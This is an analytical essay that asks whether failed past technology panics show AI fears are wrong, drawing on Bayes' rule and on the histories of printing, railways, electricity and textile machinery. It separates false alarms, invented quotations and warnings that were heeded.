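# Do Failed Technology Panics Show That Fears About AI Are Wrong?

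## Stating the argument from past technology panics

A technology panic is widespread public alarm about a new technology, whether or not the alarm proved justified. Lists of such panics usually start with writing or the printing press and run through railways, the telegraph, electric light and radio to the internet. A typical list, in Magid's (2024) *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*, includes a 1474 petition by scribes asking Genoa to outlaw printing, nineteenth-century worries that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and a belief that the telephone might cause deafness.

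Fears about artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work people once thought only human minds could do, range from lost jobs to the death of everyone on Earth. A common reply is that people also feared printing, railways and electricity, and those fears came to nothing, so the fears about AI probably will too. This is the argument from past panics. Part of its appeal is that anyone can use it without knowing how AI systems work.

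Two of the argument's best-known statements date from June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared. On 6 June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", which Fortune (2023) called a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words, on the site of his firm, a16z. Andreessen wrote that "every new technology that matters" has "sparked a moral panic", and he named electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He credited his examples to the Pessimists Archive, a website that reproduces old newspaper articles with the alarmist passages highlighted in yellow, including fears about AI that go back to the 1950s, according to Daily Maverick.

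The other statement came on 22 June in Toronto, at a public debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, spoke against the motion (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). He recalled that Socrates had opposed writing and that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press. When his opponent Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, said that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun answered that people had made the same argument about computers fifty years earlier. He too pointed to the Pessimists Archive.

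### The premises

Neither man set his reasoning out in steps. Put in order, it runs:

1. Many earlier technologies, among them printing, railways and electricity, set off widespread fear of serious harm.
2. In all or nearly all of those cases the fear proved wrong.
3. AI is a new technology that has set off widespread fear of serious harm.
4. AI resembles the earlier technologies in whatever made those fears wrong.
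5. So the fears about AI are probably wrong.

Most people who use the argument leave out premise 4, the claim of resemblance, although nothing about AI follows without it. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a May 2023 report by Grady and Castro for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a research institute in Washington, gives the claim its own heading, "This Time Is Not Different". Grady and Castro's evidence is that critics forget the past. The technology critic Tristan Harris, for instance, said that nobody had got upset about bicycles, when newspapers had accused bicycles of turning people insane. This shows that people often claim on bad grounds that a new technology is an exception. That is some reason to distrust the next such claim, but it does not show that exceptions never occur.

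ITIF returned to the point in September 2025 and was more candid about how much depends on it. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* concedes that if AI really is a technology like none before, the benign outcome of the last two hundred years "is much less reassuring". The rest of the commentary argues that AI is continuous with earlier technology. It traces neural networks to the 1940s and machine learning to the 1950s, and attributes the recent leap to more data and cheaper computing.

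A different weakness of Premise 2 is that "wrong" is ambiguous. It can mean that the harm never came, that it came but was small, that it came and people brought it under control, or that it came and the benefits outweighed it. In the headline of *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a Cato Institute commentary of 13 November, Schlott (2026) appeals to a history in which technology makes lives "better, not worse". In its 2025 commentary, ITIF grants that the great technologies brought pollution, traffic and climate change, but judges the balance "overwhelmingly positive". Both are claims about technology's net effect, and a net benefit does not make a warning about a particular harm false. Somebody who had warned in 1900 that burning coal and oil would change the climate would have been right, even if ITIF's verdict is correct.

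### How the argument changes with the fear

Most of the catalogued panics concern morals, minds and manners. Grady and Castro draw their examples from printed books, recorded sound and film. Newspapers blamed novels for suicides, and in 1927 a physician in Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Their clearest example is Herbert Samuel, who as British Home Secretary in 1916 blamed films for much of the rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, as Home Secretary again, he told Parliament that the cinema prevented more crime than it caused. This record counts directly against the fear that chatbots will corrupt the young.

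The argument bears much less on other fears, but people do stretch it to cover them. Magid starts from the 2023 statement in which scientists and entrepreneurs called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and answers it with past panics about telegraphs, telephones and Kodak cameras. His summary of what past panics had in common lists danger to children, bodies, morality, privacy, mental faculties, jobs and relationships, but it does not include extinction. The Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* makes a closer comparison, between nine old panics and worries about jobs, culture and the water and power that data centres use.

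The argument has better data when the fears are about jobs, and it also has a mechanism. Andreessen's a16z essay argues that machines lower prices, people spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates new work. Economists call the opposite assumption, that there is a fixed amount of work, the lump of labour fallacy. Andreessen writes that by late 2019, after scares about outsourcing and automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. *Don't Panic* (Higgins, 2026), a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, makes the same case from farming, which once employed most people, and calls such fears "usually misplaced". John Stossel's Townhall column *Free AI* (2026) recalls a prediction that automation would bring 15 percent unemployment.

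The favourite example is the cash machine. US Vice President Vance used it in a speech that The Washington Times (2025) covered that March. He said that people in the 1970s feared cash machines would replace bank tellers, but that more people now work in customer service in finance than did then. The example is now less convincing for tellers. An essay in (Roughly) Daily replies that the story might have been true in 2000 or 2005, but that teller employment has since "fallen off a cliff", mainly because of the iPhone. In Fortune (2026), the chief economist of the investment firm Vanguard also considered mobile banking, but counted the new jobs it created, such as cybersecurity analysts and payment-platform engineers, and concluded that fears of widespread job loss are "likely overblown". Both accounts can be right, because one follows a single occupation and the other the whole labour market.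 Whether the old fear "proved wrong" depends on whether it was about tellers or about jobs overall, and on the year in which one checks.

A different version of the argument applies to accidents. Before the Toronto debate, LeCun told The Hub that AI safety is "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe, and that demanding the solution now is like demanding safe turbojets in 1930. This version can accept that past fears had a basis, since machines did fail and became safer after engineers studied the failures. ITIF argued similarly in a 2025 commentary that AI's risks are real and that people will manage them through evolving rules and practices. The reasoning is sound as long as the early failures leave somebody able to learn from them.

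That condition is in dispute when the fear is extinction. Fear that AI will cause human extinction surged in September 2026. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces the surge to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the probability that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10 percent.

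Columnists quickly answered fears about AI with examples of past panics. *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) was introduced by a line about a technological timeline "littered with apocalyptic warnings". A day later, *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (Kitson, 2026) described an "unnecessary and overblown existential panic" with any new technology, and cited 1940s newspapers that expected the first electronic computers to reduce humanity to "degenerate serfs". PJ Media's *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All* (2026) added fears about trains, electric light, the hole in the ozone layer and the Y2K bug, which was expected to make computers fail when the year 2000 began.

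James A. Lewis had already gone further than any of them in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He called fear of AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". His cases include famine, overpopulation and a pundit's warning in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. A pandemic did follow, but Lewis counts the warning as wrong because Covid-19, by his count, killed 7 million. More important, he makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he calls "the only technology ever built that has the potential for existential catastrophe".

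Given that exception, a long list of failed panics can't settle whether AI could cause extinction. We also need to know whether AI is more like radio or more like the bomb, and Lewis asserts the answer without arguing for it. Mint's *Why fears over an AI apocalypse could do India good* also starts from the bomb but draws nearly the opposite lesson, that inventors should not be the only ones to govern a technology with such destructive potential.

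### How much the conclusion claims

People draw conclusions of very different strength from this record. The strongest is that AI is safe, or at least that it will not kill us. Lewis holds this view, saying that the question is not whether those who warn of extinction are right, "since they are not". No list of past cases could support that much certainty, especially one that includes an exception.

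A milder conclusion is that the fears are probably exaggerated. The Dossier roughly takes this position, allowing that this time could be different but siding with the historical record. This conclusion is easier to defend, but it reassures much less than it seems to, because a greatly exaggerated fear can still describe the largest danger around. If Hubinger's 10 percent is ten times too high, the remaining 1 percent risk to 8 billion people still amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

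Others use the record of past panics to place the burden of proof on those who warn about AI. Andreessen asks them, "What is the testable hypothesis?" Grady and Castro want legislators to hold off on new rules for generative AI, which produces text, images and music, until the panic has passed. They divide the panic cycle into four stages: trusting beginnings, rising panic, deflating fears and moving on. In the accompanying press release, ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023), Castro tells policymakers to "remain calm".

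This last conclusion is about what to do, so it needs a premise about how much harm each possible mistake would cause, and the history of panics does not supply one. Regulating a harmless technology and leaving a dangerous one alone are both mistakes, but one may do far more harm than the other. The cycle also leaves out fears that turn out to be right, so a legislator in the middle of a rising panic cannot use it to tell whether the fear is justified. Waiting for calm does little damage only if the feared harm would not arrive first.

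Neither Grady and Castro nor Andreessen concludes that fears about AI are wrong solely because past technology panics were. Grady and Castro accept laws against actual harms and say that many people in the past had legitimate concerns. Andreessen says that a moral panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about. His case against the risk of extinction rests mainly on a separate claim, that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and the strength of that claim does not depend on past panics.

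### Induction, base rates and Bayes' rule

The argument from past panics is an induction, an inference from observed cases to one not yet observed. For example, a commuter whose train has been punctual all year expects it to be punctual tomorrow. An induction can have true premises and a false conclusion, so its strength depends on how probable the premises make the conclusion.

To put a number on that, one picks a reference class, the set of past cases with which to compare the new one, and finds the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that class. The choice matters. A flat above a restaurant kitchen belongs to the class of all flats and to the class of flats above kitchens, and fires are presumably commoner in the smaller class. (Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the reference class problem.)

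Bayes' rule then says how far new evidence should move someone from the base rate. It uses the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. In terms of odds,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a building has a fire on 1 evening in 1,000. Its smoke detector sounds on 95 percent of evenings with a fire, and burnt toast sets it off on 5 percent of evenings without one. The likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19, so an alarm raises the odds of a fire from 1:999 to 19:999, a probability of about 1.9 percent. Counting alarms gives the same result. Over 100,000 evenings, the detector sounds on 95 of the 100 evenings with a fire and 4,995 of the 99,900 without one, so 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real.

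So more than 98 in 100 alarms are false, but when an alarm sounds, a fire is still almost nineteen times as probable as it was before. The residents are also right to walk downstairs, because it takes them only two minutes.

If a worse detector sounds on 90 percent of the evenings without a fire, the likelihood ratio drops to 95/90, or about 1.06, and an alarm raises the probability of a fire only from 0.1 percent to 0.11 percent. The alarm is then nearly worthless as evidence, but the building's risk of fire hasn't changed.

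### The strongest version

A careful defender of the argument can give up the claim that every past fear was silly and say instead that public alarm is like the bad detector. New technologies alarm people whether or not they are dangerous. The losses are easy to picture, while the gains are, as The Dossier puts it, "diffuse and slow". Threatened trades, campaigners who need donations and newspapers that need readers all have reasons to amplify a fear, as Grady and Castro argue at length. Pitcher suspects the AI industry as well, because scare stories keep investors interested. (That motive fits a chief executive better than a researcher who is resigning.)

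People who predict disaster also tend to imagine the new machine in an otherwise unchanged society, but societies adapt. Grady and Castro describe how the American musicians' union, afraid that records would destroy live work, banned its members from recording in 1942. The dispute ended with royalties for the members, and live music in the United States now earns far more than it did in the 1970s. Finally, every generation has had a plausible story about why its own machine, unlike earlier ones, would be ruinous. If such stories are about equally common for harmless and dangerous technologies, their likelihood ratio is close to 1, and another such story, however vivid, should hardly move anyone's estimate from the base rate of technologies that end civilisation, which looks very low.

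This is a much better argument than a page of funny headlines, because it gives a real reason to discount alarm as such. But evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, such as an alarm from a bad detector, leaves the odds unchanged, so it cannot lower them. Someone who worries about AI because of a described mechanism or an experiment, and not because other people are worried, has a different kind of evidence, which the history of panics does not cancel. The conclusion then depends on the base rate, and so on whether AI belongs with bicycles and radio or with the few technologies that could, by misuse or malfunction, kill all humans.

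The argument therefore has to survive seven questions, in this order:

1. Did people fear printing, railways and electricity in the way the lists say, and did those fears prove wrong? Or did some of the harm come, or fail to come only because people acted on the warning?
2. How did the examples get onto the lists? A collection of alarms that look absurd today leaves out the alarms that do not, which is a form of survivorship bias, the error of treating cases that passed a filter as typical of all cases.
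3. How much can a record without a single extinction show about a technology that might cause one?
4. Nobody could look back on a catastrophe that left no survivors. Should the estimate include a correction for that?
5. Humanity has lasted a very long time. Is that evidence about technologies that are new?
6. Do popular panics belong in one reference class with reasoned estimates by specialists, who name a mechanism that others can check?
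7. How have earlier warnings about AI itself turned out?

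## Checking the history: printing, railways and electricity

Premise 2 of the argument is that the old fears proved wrong. To check it, we need to know who held each fear, what they expected, what evidence they had and what then happened. The usual lists of these fears give only a quotation.

The fears fall into five groups. Some were false, meaning the harm would not have happened even if nobody had acted on the warning. Some were made up later and appear in no known document from the time. Some came true, and society accepted the harm, often because more people gained than lost. Some were justified, but people prevented the harm. Historians or doctors still disagree about a few.

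### Printing

Johannes Trithemius, abbot of Sponheim in the Rhineland, wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492, about forty years after Gutenberg's first books. He told his monks to keep copying by hand. His reasons were partly spiritual, since copying kept monks busy and made them attend to scripture, and partly practical. He thought writing on parchment would last a thousand years, but printers used paper, and a paper book might last two hundred at most. He also complained that printed books were often careless in spelling and appearance. He didn't oppose printing itself, though, and a Mainz printer published the book in 1494.

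The forecast about paper was reasonable on what he knew, because Europeans had far longer experience of parchment. It was also wrong. Most of the fifty or so surviving copies of Gutenberg's Bible are on paper, more than 550 years later. (The cheap wood-pulp paper of the nineteenth century did crumble within decades, but Trithemius can't have had that in mind.)

His complaint about errors was correct, because a printer's mistake could spoil a whole edition rather than a single copy. In 1631, the King's printers in London produced a Bible that mistakenly told readers to commit adultery. But scribes had always made mistakes too, and a printer could at least correct the next edition. Readers accepted printed books despite the errors.

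Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano, was much angrier. In the early 1470s he addressed a polemic against printing to the Doge, who ignored it. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* separates the polemic's two complaints. As a monk, de Strata objected that printers sold erotic verse so cheaply that even young girls were learning sin from Ovid. As a scribe, he objected that printers were swilling wine while the Italian writer lived "like a beast in a stall".

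De Strata was right that Ovid had become cheap. It is hard to measure whether Venetian girls became more sinful, so that fear can count as a false alarm for the sake of argument. His other complaint was accurate. Printing destroyed most of the market for hand-copied books, which his monastery and many others depended on for income. The scribes of Genoa, whose petition begins Magid's list, also correctly saw that a machine would take their trade. Some scribes adapted. Peter Schoeffer, who had copied manuscripts in Paris, joined Gutenberg's workshop and became one of the leading printers of the century.

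LeCun said in Toronto that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, which simplifies the history. The Church was one of the first big customers for printing, and Gutenberg's press produced indulgences for it in the 1450s. Rome never banned printing itself, but churchmen feared heresy and sedition in print. In 1515 Pope Leo X issued a decree that praised printing as useful but required church approval for every new book.

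Two years later Martin Luther began his quarrel with Rome, and printers carried it across Germany. Jared Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014) tried to measure how much difference they made. Rich and literate cities might have attracted both printers and Protestants, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where printing spread from, to isolate the effect of the press. He estimated that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. The method assumes that being near Mainz affected a city's religion only through printing, which is open to doubt, but the result fits what people on both sides believed at the time.

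So the Church predicted the consequences of printing rather well, though a Protestant would not call the outcome a harm. The fear of sedition also proved at least partly right, and the harm there is easier to judge. In 1525 printers printed thousands of copies of the demands of rebellious German peasants, and the lords who crushed the revolt killed perhaps 100,000 people. Printing was only one of several causes.

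Printing also did damage that none of these critics foresaw. The *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for detecting and prosecuting witches, appeared in the 1480s and went through many editions. In *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (2024), Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Yuan studied 553 cities over nearly three centuries and found that new editions of the manual, together with trials in neighbouring cities, made a city more likely to start its own trials. Historians estimate that roughly 40,000 to 60,000 people were executed for witchcraft in Europe. Religious conflict and the courts also mattered, so we can't attribute all those deaths to the book. A list of technology panics would still leave out this serious harm of printing, because nobody panicked about it.

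### The Ottoman ban

In 2024 LeCun used another story about printing to warn against restricting AI. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the Ottoman Empire had banned printing in Arabic for about two hundred years, partly to protect its calligraphers. In the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II forbade printing in 1485 on pain of death, and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515.

Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, treats the story that the sultans banned printing as a rumour and traces its history. It started in early modern Europe, nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted it, and twentieth-century historians made it standard. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) reproduces, she concludes that the sources available today do not support the claim of a ban. She thinks European scholars took up the story to explain why the Ottomans had fallen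 short of Europe. The historian Ann Blair, who taught her, recalls in her *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* (2023) that the prize-winning article grew out of reading for a graduate exam, which hints at how long the story had gone unchecked.

The rumour of a ban may have started with early European reports. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, quotes the Habsburg ambassador Busbecq, who wrote that the Turks would not take up printing because their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed, and that they refused public clocks to protect the authority of the muezzins. But Busbecq was describing reluctance, which can exist without a decree. Pearse also reports a suggestion by the historian John-Paul Ghobrial that one of the early reports may concern a narrower rule, against non-Muslims printing in the language of their Muslim rulers.

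Printing in Ottoman Turkish did come late. Jews had printed Hebrew books in Istanbul since the 1490s, but the first Turkish-Muslim press opened only in 1727. Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* lists the competing explanations: sultans' decrees, opposition from scribes, a lack of buyers and the difficulty of setting Arabic script in type. The 1727 decree permitting the press set out as many as ten benefits of printing, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. Yet printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire began in earnest only in the nineteenth century, which is evidence against the view that a ban had been the main obstacle.

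Nobody can prove that no decree existed, but a story that first appeared abroad, long after the event, should not count as evidence in an argument about AI. Even a genuine ban would be evidence that delaying a useful technology does harm, not that anyone's fear of printing was mistaken.

### What doctors supposedly said about trains

The most quotable railway panics are medical, and their documentation is the worst.

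Gizmodo, for example, presents the story of the Bavarian doctors as fact. It reports that around 1835 the Royal Bavarian Medical College declared that rapid motion would give passengers "delirium furiosum", a raving madness. According to Gizmodo, the college said that even watching a passing train could cause it, so the state should put a high fence along both sides of the track. Gizmodo gives the wording in English and shows that an American magazine was already mocking the report in 1920.

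The historian Stephan Deutinger, who has written at length about Bavaria's first railways, calls the alleged report a legend that still appears in history books (*Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“*, 2012). He also discusses the expert opinions that do exist, which are in the archive of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and deal with an entirely different subject.

In 1815 the engineer Joseph von Baader applied for a patent on a mainly horse-powered system of iron roads. The Academy asked three physicists and mathematicians to assess it. One accepted that the invention was new and would work, but guessed that it would suit only certain districts. Another found parts of the design clumsy but still recommended support. The third, Julius Konrad von Yelin, criticised its mechanical flaws and its cost, though he admitted that nobody had directly asked him about cost. Baader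 got his patent. Ten years later the state gave him 8,000 gulden for a test track of about 250 metres in the park at Nymphenburg, and three commissions inspected it. The Academy's delegates applauded it. The government's own officials concluded that railways could pay in special cases but never in general, and King Ludwig I preferred canals.

So there were real Bavarian sceptics, and they badly misjudged the business. They worried about money and machinery, and madness does not appear in Deutinger's account.

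The other well-known medical warning is attributed to Dionysius Lardner, professor of natural philosophy and astronomy in London, who supposedly said that high-speed rail travel was impossible because passengers would be unable to breathe and would die of asphyxia. Editors on Wikipedia's discussion page, *Talk:Dionysius Lardner*, could trace the quotation only as far as *Outrageous Inventions*, a 56-page children's book that gives no source. *Thursday Trivia*, from the car blog Hooniverse, also reports that no record shows Lardner holding this opinion. The Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner* gives a different version, in which the passengers suffocate in tunnels, and a quotation whose meaning changes between tellings usually has no original.

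The tunnel version may have some basis in fact. Steam engines filled tunnels with fumes, and part of Pragnell's doctoral thesis, *Early British Railway Tunnels* (2016), covers a dispute over ventilation in which Lardner took part. Lardner also made a well-known prediction about a different tunnel danger during the parliamentary hearings on the Great Western Railway. He calculated that a train whose brakes failed on the slope inside Box Tunnel would reach more than 120 miles an hour and break up. This was a false alarm that could be checked, and the line's engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, pointed out that Lardner had left out air resistance and friction.

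Lardner is remembered for an alarm he probably never raised, but his most instructive mistake, now largely forgotten, was to find no fault with a dangerous locomotive. After the new engine's boiler exploded at Reading, Pennsylvania, its manufacturer paid him to investigate, and he blamed lightning. A committee of the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, replied that there had been no lightning, and found faulty pumps and weak cast iron.

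A third story is that Victorians expected women's uteruses to fly out of their bodies on trains travelling at fifty miles an hour. Mental Floss credits it to the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, speaking to a Wall Street Journal technology site, and McGill University's science office repeats it in nearly the same words. The claim has been traced only to that modern interview, not to any Victorian doctor. Similar stories are older than railways. On his first coach journey from Scotland to London, Lord Campbell, later Lord Chancellor, was warned that travelling at eight miles an hour had killed several passengers by apoplexy and that he should rest a day in York.

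Scientific American's *Wear of the System by Railway Traveling* describes a later test of how rail travel affects breathing, and its undramatic result is more informative than any of the quotations. A Dr Smith rode in all three classes of English carriage and on the engine with a spirometer, which measures the volume of breath. After 73 series of experiments, he found that people breathed more on a train, by about 150 cubic inches a minute in first class, 200 in second and 250 on the engine.

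### What trains did do

Early passengers were frightened all the same. Pragnell counts speed and dark tunnels among their greatest fears. Fyfe's *On the Opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, 1830* describes the public as both delighted by the new line and shocked by its dangers. The public had reason to be shocked. On the opening day, 15 September 1830, an engine ran over and killed William Huskisson, a member of Parliament. According to American Heritage, the train had no brakes or whistle.

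Pragnell finds that the anti-railway lobby promoted the fear of tunnels, and he judges it unjustified because so few people died in them. His judgment seems right for the fears of collapse, foul air and darkness. Most tunnel deaths came from an ordinary hazard, collisions between trains. A collision in Sutton Tunnel in Cheshire killed nine people in 1851. In 1861, two trains collided in Clayton Tunnel near Brighton after a signal failed and a signalman misread a telegraph message, killing 23 people and injuring 176.

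Newspapers also reported on "railway madmen". History Facts' *People thought trains would cause “railway madmen”* cites an 1864 New York Times article about a passenger who raved, accused others of theft and tried to jump from the moving train. Witnesses thought he had delirium tremens, a consequence of heavy drinking, but other papers presented such cases as a whole class of lunatics. This was a panic of the kind the lists describe, in which newspapers inflated a few odd incidents into a danger that did not exist.

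"Railway spine" is harder to classify. After collisions, some passengers with no visible wound complained of pain, trembling and weakness, and sued. Hektoen International, a journal of medical history, recounts how the surgeon Frederic Skey mocked such claims in 1857, including one from a man who demanded compensation for a concussion of the brain and spine but then went out shooting snipe. Skey testified sceptically, but the man won £2,000. In 1866 another surgeon, John Eric Erichsen, argued in a book on railway injuries that the condition was real. Doctors no longer accept Erichsen's theory about the spinal cord, but they would probably recognise trauma in a survivor described in ianVisits' *How steam trains drove Victorians to acts of madness*. Years after his accident, the man sweated and gripped his seat whenever the train crossed the points. People still argue about how many of the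 other claimants had trauma, a physical injury or an unfounded claim.

The main fear, that trains would crash and kill people, came true repeatedly. By 1879 there had been enough disasters to fill a book, Adams's *Notes on Railroad Accidents*. Staff fared worse than passengers. According to *American Heritage*, one in every 117 American trainmen died at work in 1889 and one in 12 was injured.

On 12 June of that year, an excursion train full of Sunday-school children and their families stalled on a hill outside Armagh, in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages so that the engine could take the front half up first. The train's brake was a type that stopped working when disconnected. The rear carriages rolled back down the hill into the next train, and about 80 people died.

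Government inspectors had recommended the remedies for years but had no power to impose them. Within three months of the crash, Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, which allowed the Board of Trade to order three things on passenger lines: block signalling, which admits only one train at a time to each section of track; interlocking, which stops a signalman from setting points and signals in conflict; and continuous automatic brakes, which come on in every carriage if the train breaks apart. 1901 was the first year in which no passenger in the United Kingdom died in a train accident. The Act was not the only reason, since the better companies had begun to adopt the equipment earlier. But fear of railway accidents looks quaint today largely because engineers and legislators acted to prevent them.

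### Electricity

The first wires carried telegraph messages, and some of the fears about them were silly. *Wired Fears* (Shells and Pebbles, 2024) discusses Padron Cipolla, a character in a Sicilian novel who blames the telegraph for drought and cites the village pharmacist as his authority. A fictional villager is weak evidence of what real villagers thought, but anyone who did believe this was wrong.

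New York's "wire panic" was different. An online history from the City University of New York describes how the danger grew. The Brush company began lighting the main avenues with high-voltage arc lamps in 1880, and by 1886 there were more than 1,500 of them. Their cables ran on poles among telegraph and telephone wires, while Edison's system, which opened in 1882, ran underground. An 1884 state law ordered big cities to bury their wires, but the companies mostly ignored it.

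On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a lineman for the telegraph company Western Union, climbed a pole in downtown Manhattan to work on low-voltage lines that should have been harmless. One of them was touching a high-voltage lighting cable many blocks away. When Feeks grasped that line with his bare hand, the current left through his steel-studded boot, and he died almost at once. His body hung smouldering in the wires above a lunchtime crowd. h2g2's *The Accidental Electrocution of John Feeks* (2023) quotes that afternoon's Evening World, which wrote that New York had never seen "a more thrilling sight".

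The warnings began before the death, though the press certainly relished the story. On 10 October, the day before the man died, the New York Sun's *Mayor Grant Right* reported the mayor's view that no insulation could make the wires safe, and Thomas Edison agreed. Edison repeated the point four days later in an interview, the Wilmington News' *Death in the Wires*. Doctors meanwhile examined the victims of other accidents. *The Electric Scare in New York*, a newspaper report of 1890, describes a man who had been cutting a wire. His burns showed that the current had travelled barely a foot, from his palm to his forearm, yet it had damaged his heart and lungs.

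Edison had a business reason to be alarmed. His companies sold direct current at low voltage, which could serve customers only within about a mile of the power station. He was losing to rivals, above all George Westinghouse, whose alternating current could travel long distances at high voltage before a transformer lowered the voltage for use. In August 1889 the Sun had published letters showing that Harold Brown, the loudest campaigner against alternating current, was working with Edison's company. After Feeks's death Edison wrote in the *North American Review* that burying high-voltage cables would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and shops, and that he would like to prohibit alternating current altogether.

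Some officials came to agree with part of this. The New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It*, of 16 October, reported that the president of the Board of Health now wanted an ordinance to limit the strength of the current, with systematic inspection. In the end the city set out to remove the wires. The companies won an injunction, but a court later lifted it, and workmen chopped down miles of cable. *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) describes how more than a thousand electric lights had already gone dark on 14 October, and how New Yorkers accepted unlit streets again during the cutting.

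Manhattan's wires went underground over the following years. Fire insurers had been issuing wiring rules since the early 1880s, and in 1897 engineers, insurers and architects agreed on a single National Electrical Code. American states and cities still adopt revised editions of it.

The panic therefore contained two warnings. The warning that a tangle of badly insulated high-voltage lines would kill people in the street was correct, and people acted on it. Nobody acted on Edison's demand to prohibit alternating current, which now supplies nearly every home in the world. The many indoor deaths he predicted did not follow, partly because of fuses, better insulation and the codes. Edison had the same commercial interest in both claims, which shows that a person's motive for raising an alarm is weak evidence of whether the alarm is correct.

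Sullivan (1995), in *Fearing electricity*, concludes from the episode that Americans of the period wanted electric light, rapid transit and gas cooking but also feared the physical hazards, and that these were often the same people. The same conclusion fits most of this history.

### Textile machinery

People who dislike new devices are called Luddites, after the machine-breakers who feared losing income. Many of those machine-breakers did lose it.

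The Luddite movement peaked in the English Midlands and north in the 1810s. The government sent around 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking a capital crime. Transformer argues that the Luddites were a fairly small group of skilled workers, never more than a few thousand in an industry of up to a million, which would explain why they got so little support. Their grievances also varied by place. In Nottinghamshire they had little to do with new technology. Workers there smashed stocking frames, a machine invented more than two hundred years earlier, mostly over low pay and shoddy goods.

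Croppers in Yorkshire trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. The trade took years to learn, but machines could do the same job with much less skill. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), cites figures from the period showing that the number of shears worked by machinery in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then, 1,170 of the 3,378 croppers were out of work and 1,445 had only part-time work. About three-quarters of the croppers had therefore lost some or all of their work within about a decade.

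Cotton handloom weavers declined more slowly and in far greater numbers. Britain had roughly 240,000 of them around 1820, about 43,000 by 1850 and almost none a generation later. Their weekly earnings fell by more than half between 1805 and 1830, partly because newcomers crowded into the trade before the power loom had taken it over. Earnings never recovered, and the loss lasted for the rest of these weavers' working lives. It was their children and grandchildren who moved into better-paid work.

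Economic historians disagree about whether workers as a whole gained much from the machines in the two generations before about 1850. Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) finds that output per worker in Britain rose 37 percent between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) estimates that ordinary workers' standard of living rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Other historians interpret the wage and price data more optimistically. War, bad harvests and a fast-growing population also held wages down. Nobody in this debate denies that workers gained a lot after about 1850.

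The usual reply to fears about jobs, that new work replaces the old, is therefore correct in the long run, but the replacement took about half a century. A cropper aged thirty in 1812 who predicted his own ruin was more accurate than an economist who told him he would find other work.

### Heeded warnings

Railway brakes and buried wires are examples of heeded warnings, which look mistaken afterwards because people acted on them and prevented the harm. They are easy to confuse with false alarms because in both cases people were afraid and the thing they feared is now rare. Today's safety is about equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1. Telling the two apart requires looking at what happened between the warning and today.

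The concept is also easy to abuse, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the harm. A believer in the Bavarian report could say that passengers stayed sane because railways put up fences. Such a claim needs evidence that the harm occurred where nobody took the precaution. Many lines had no fences, and their passengers did not go mad. But trains without automatic brakes ran away and killed people, at Armagh and elsewhere, and unburied cables killed linemen.

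The Y2K bug, which PJ Media put on its list of silly panics, is hard to judge. Companies and governments spent enormous sums repairing software before the year 2000, and little went wrong. Some countries that spent far less also had little trouble, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries relied less on old computer systems and could use software that others had already repaired, so they are a poor comparison. Programmers did find and fix some serious faults, and nobody knows how bad things would have been if they had not. Another question is why such lists seldom include the warnings about lead, asbestos and the ozone layer.

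### How many false alarms are left

Here are the fears from this history, sorted by outcome.

| Fear | Who raised it | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed paper books will perish within 200 years | Trithemius | Many survive after 550 | False |
| Cheap erotic verse will corrupt readers | De Strata | No sign of general ruin | False |
| Tunnels will be death traps | Anti-railway lobby, Lardner | Few deaths, mostly ordinary collisions | False |
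| Trains will fill with madmen | Newspapers | A few isolated incidents | False |
| Telegraph wires cause drought | Villagers, according to a novelist | Wires do not affect rain | False |
| Alternating current is too dangerous to allow | Edison | It became the world standard | False |
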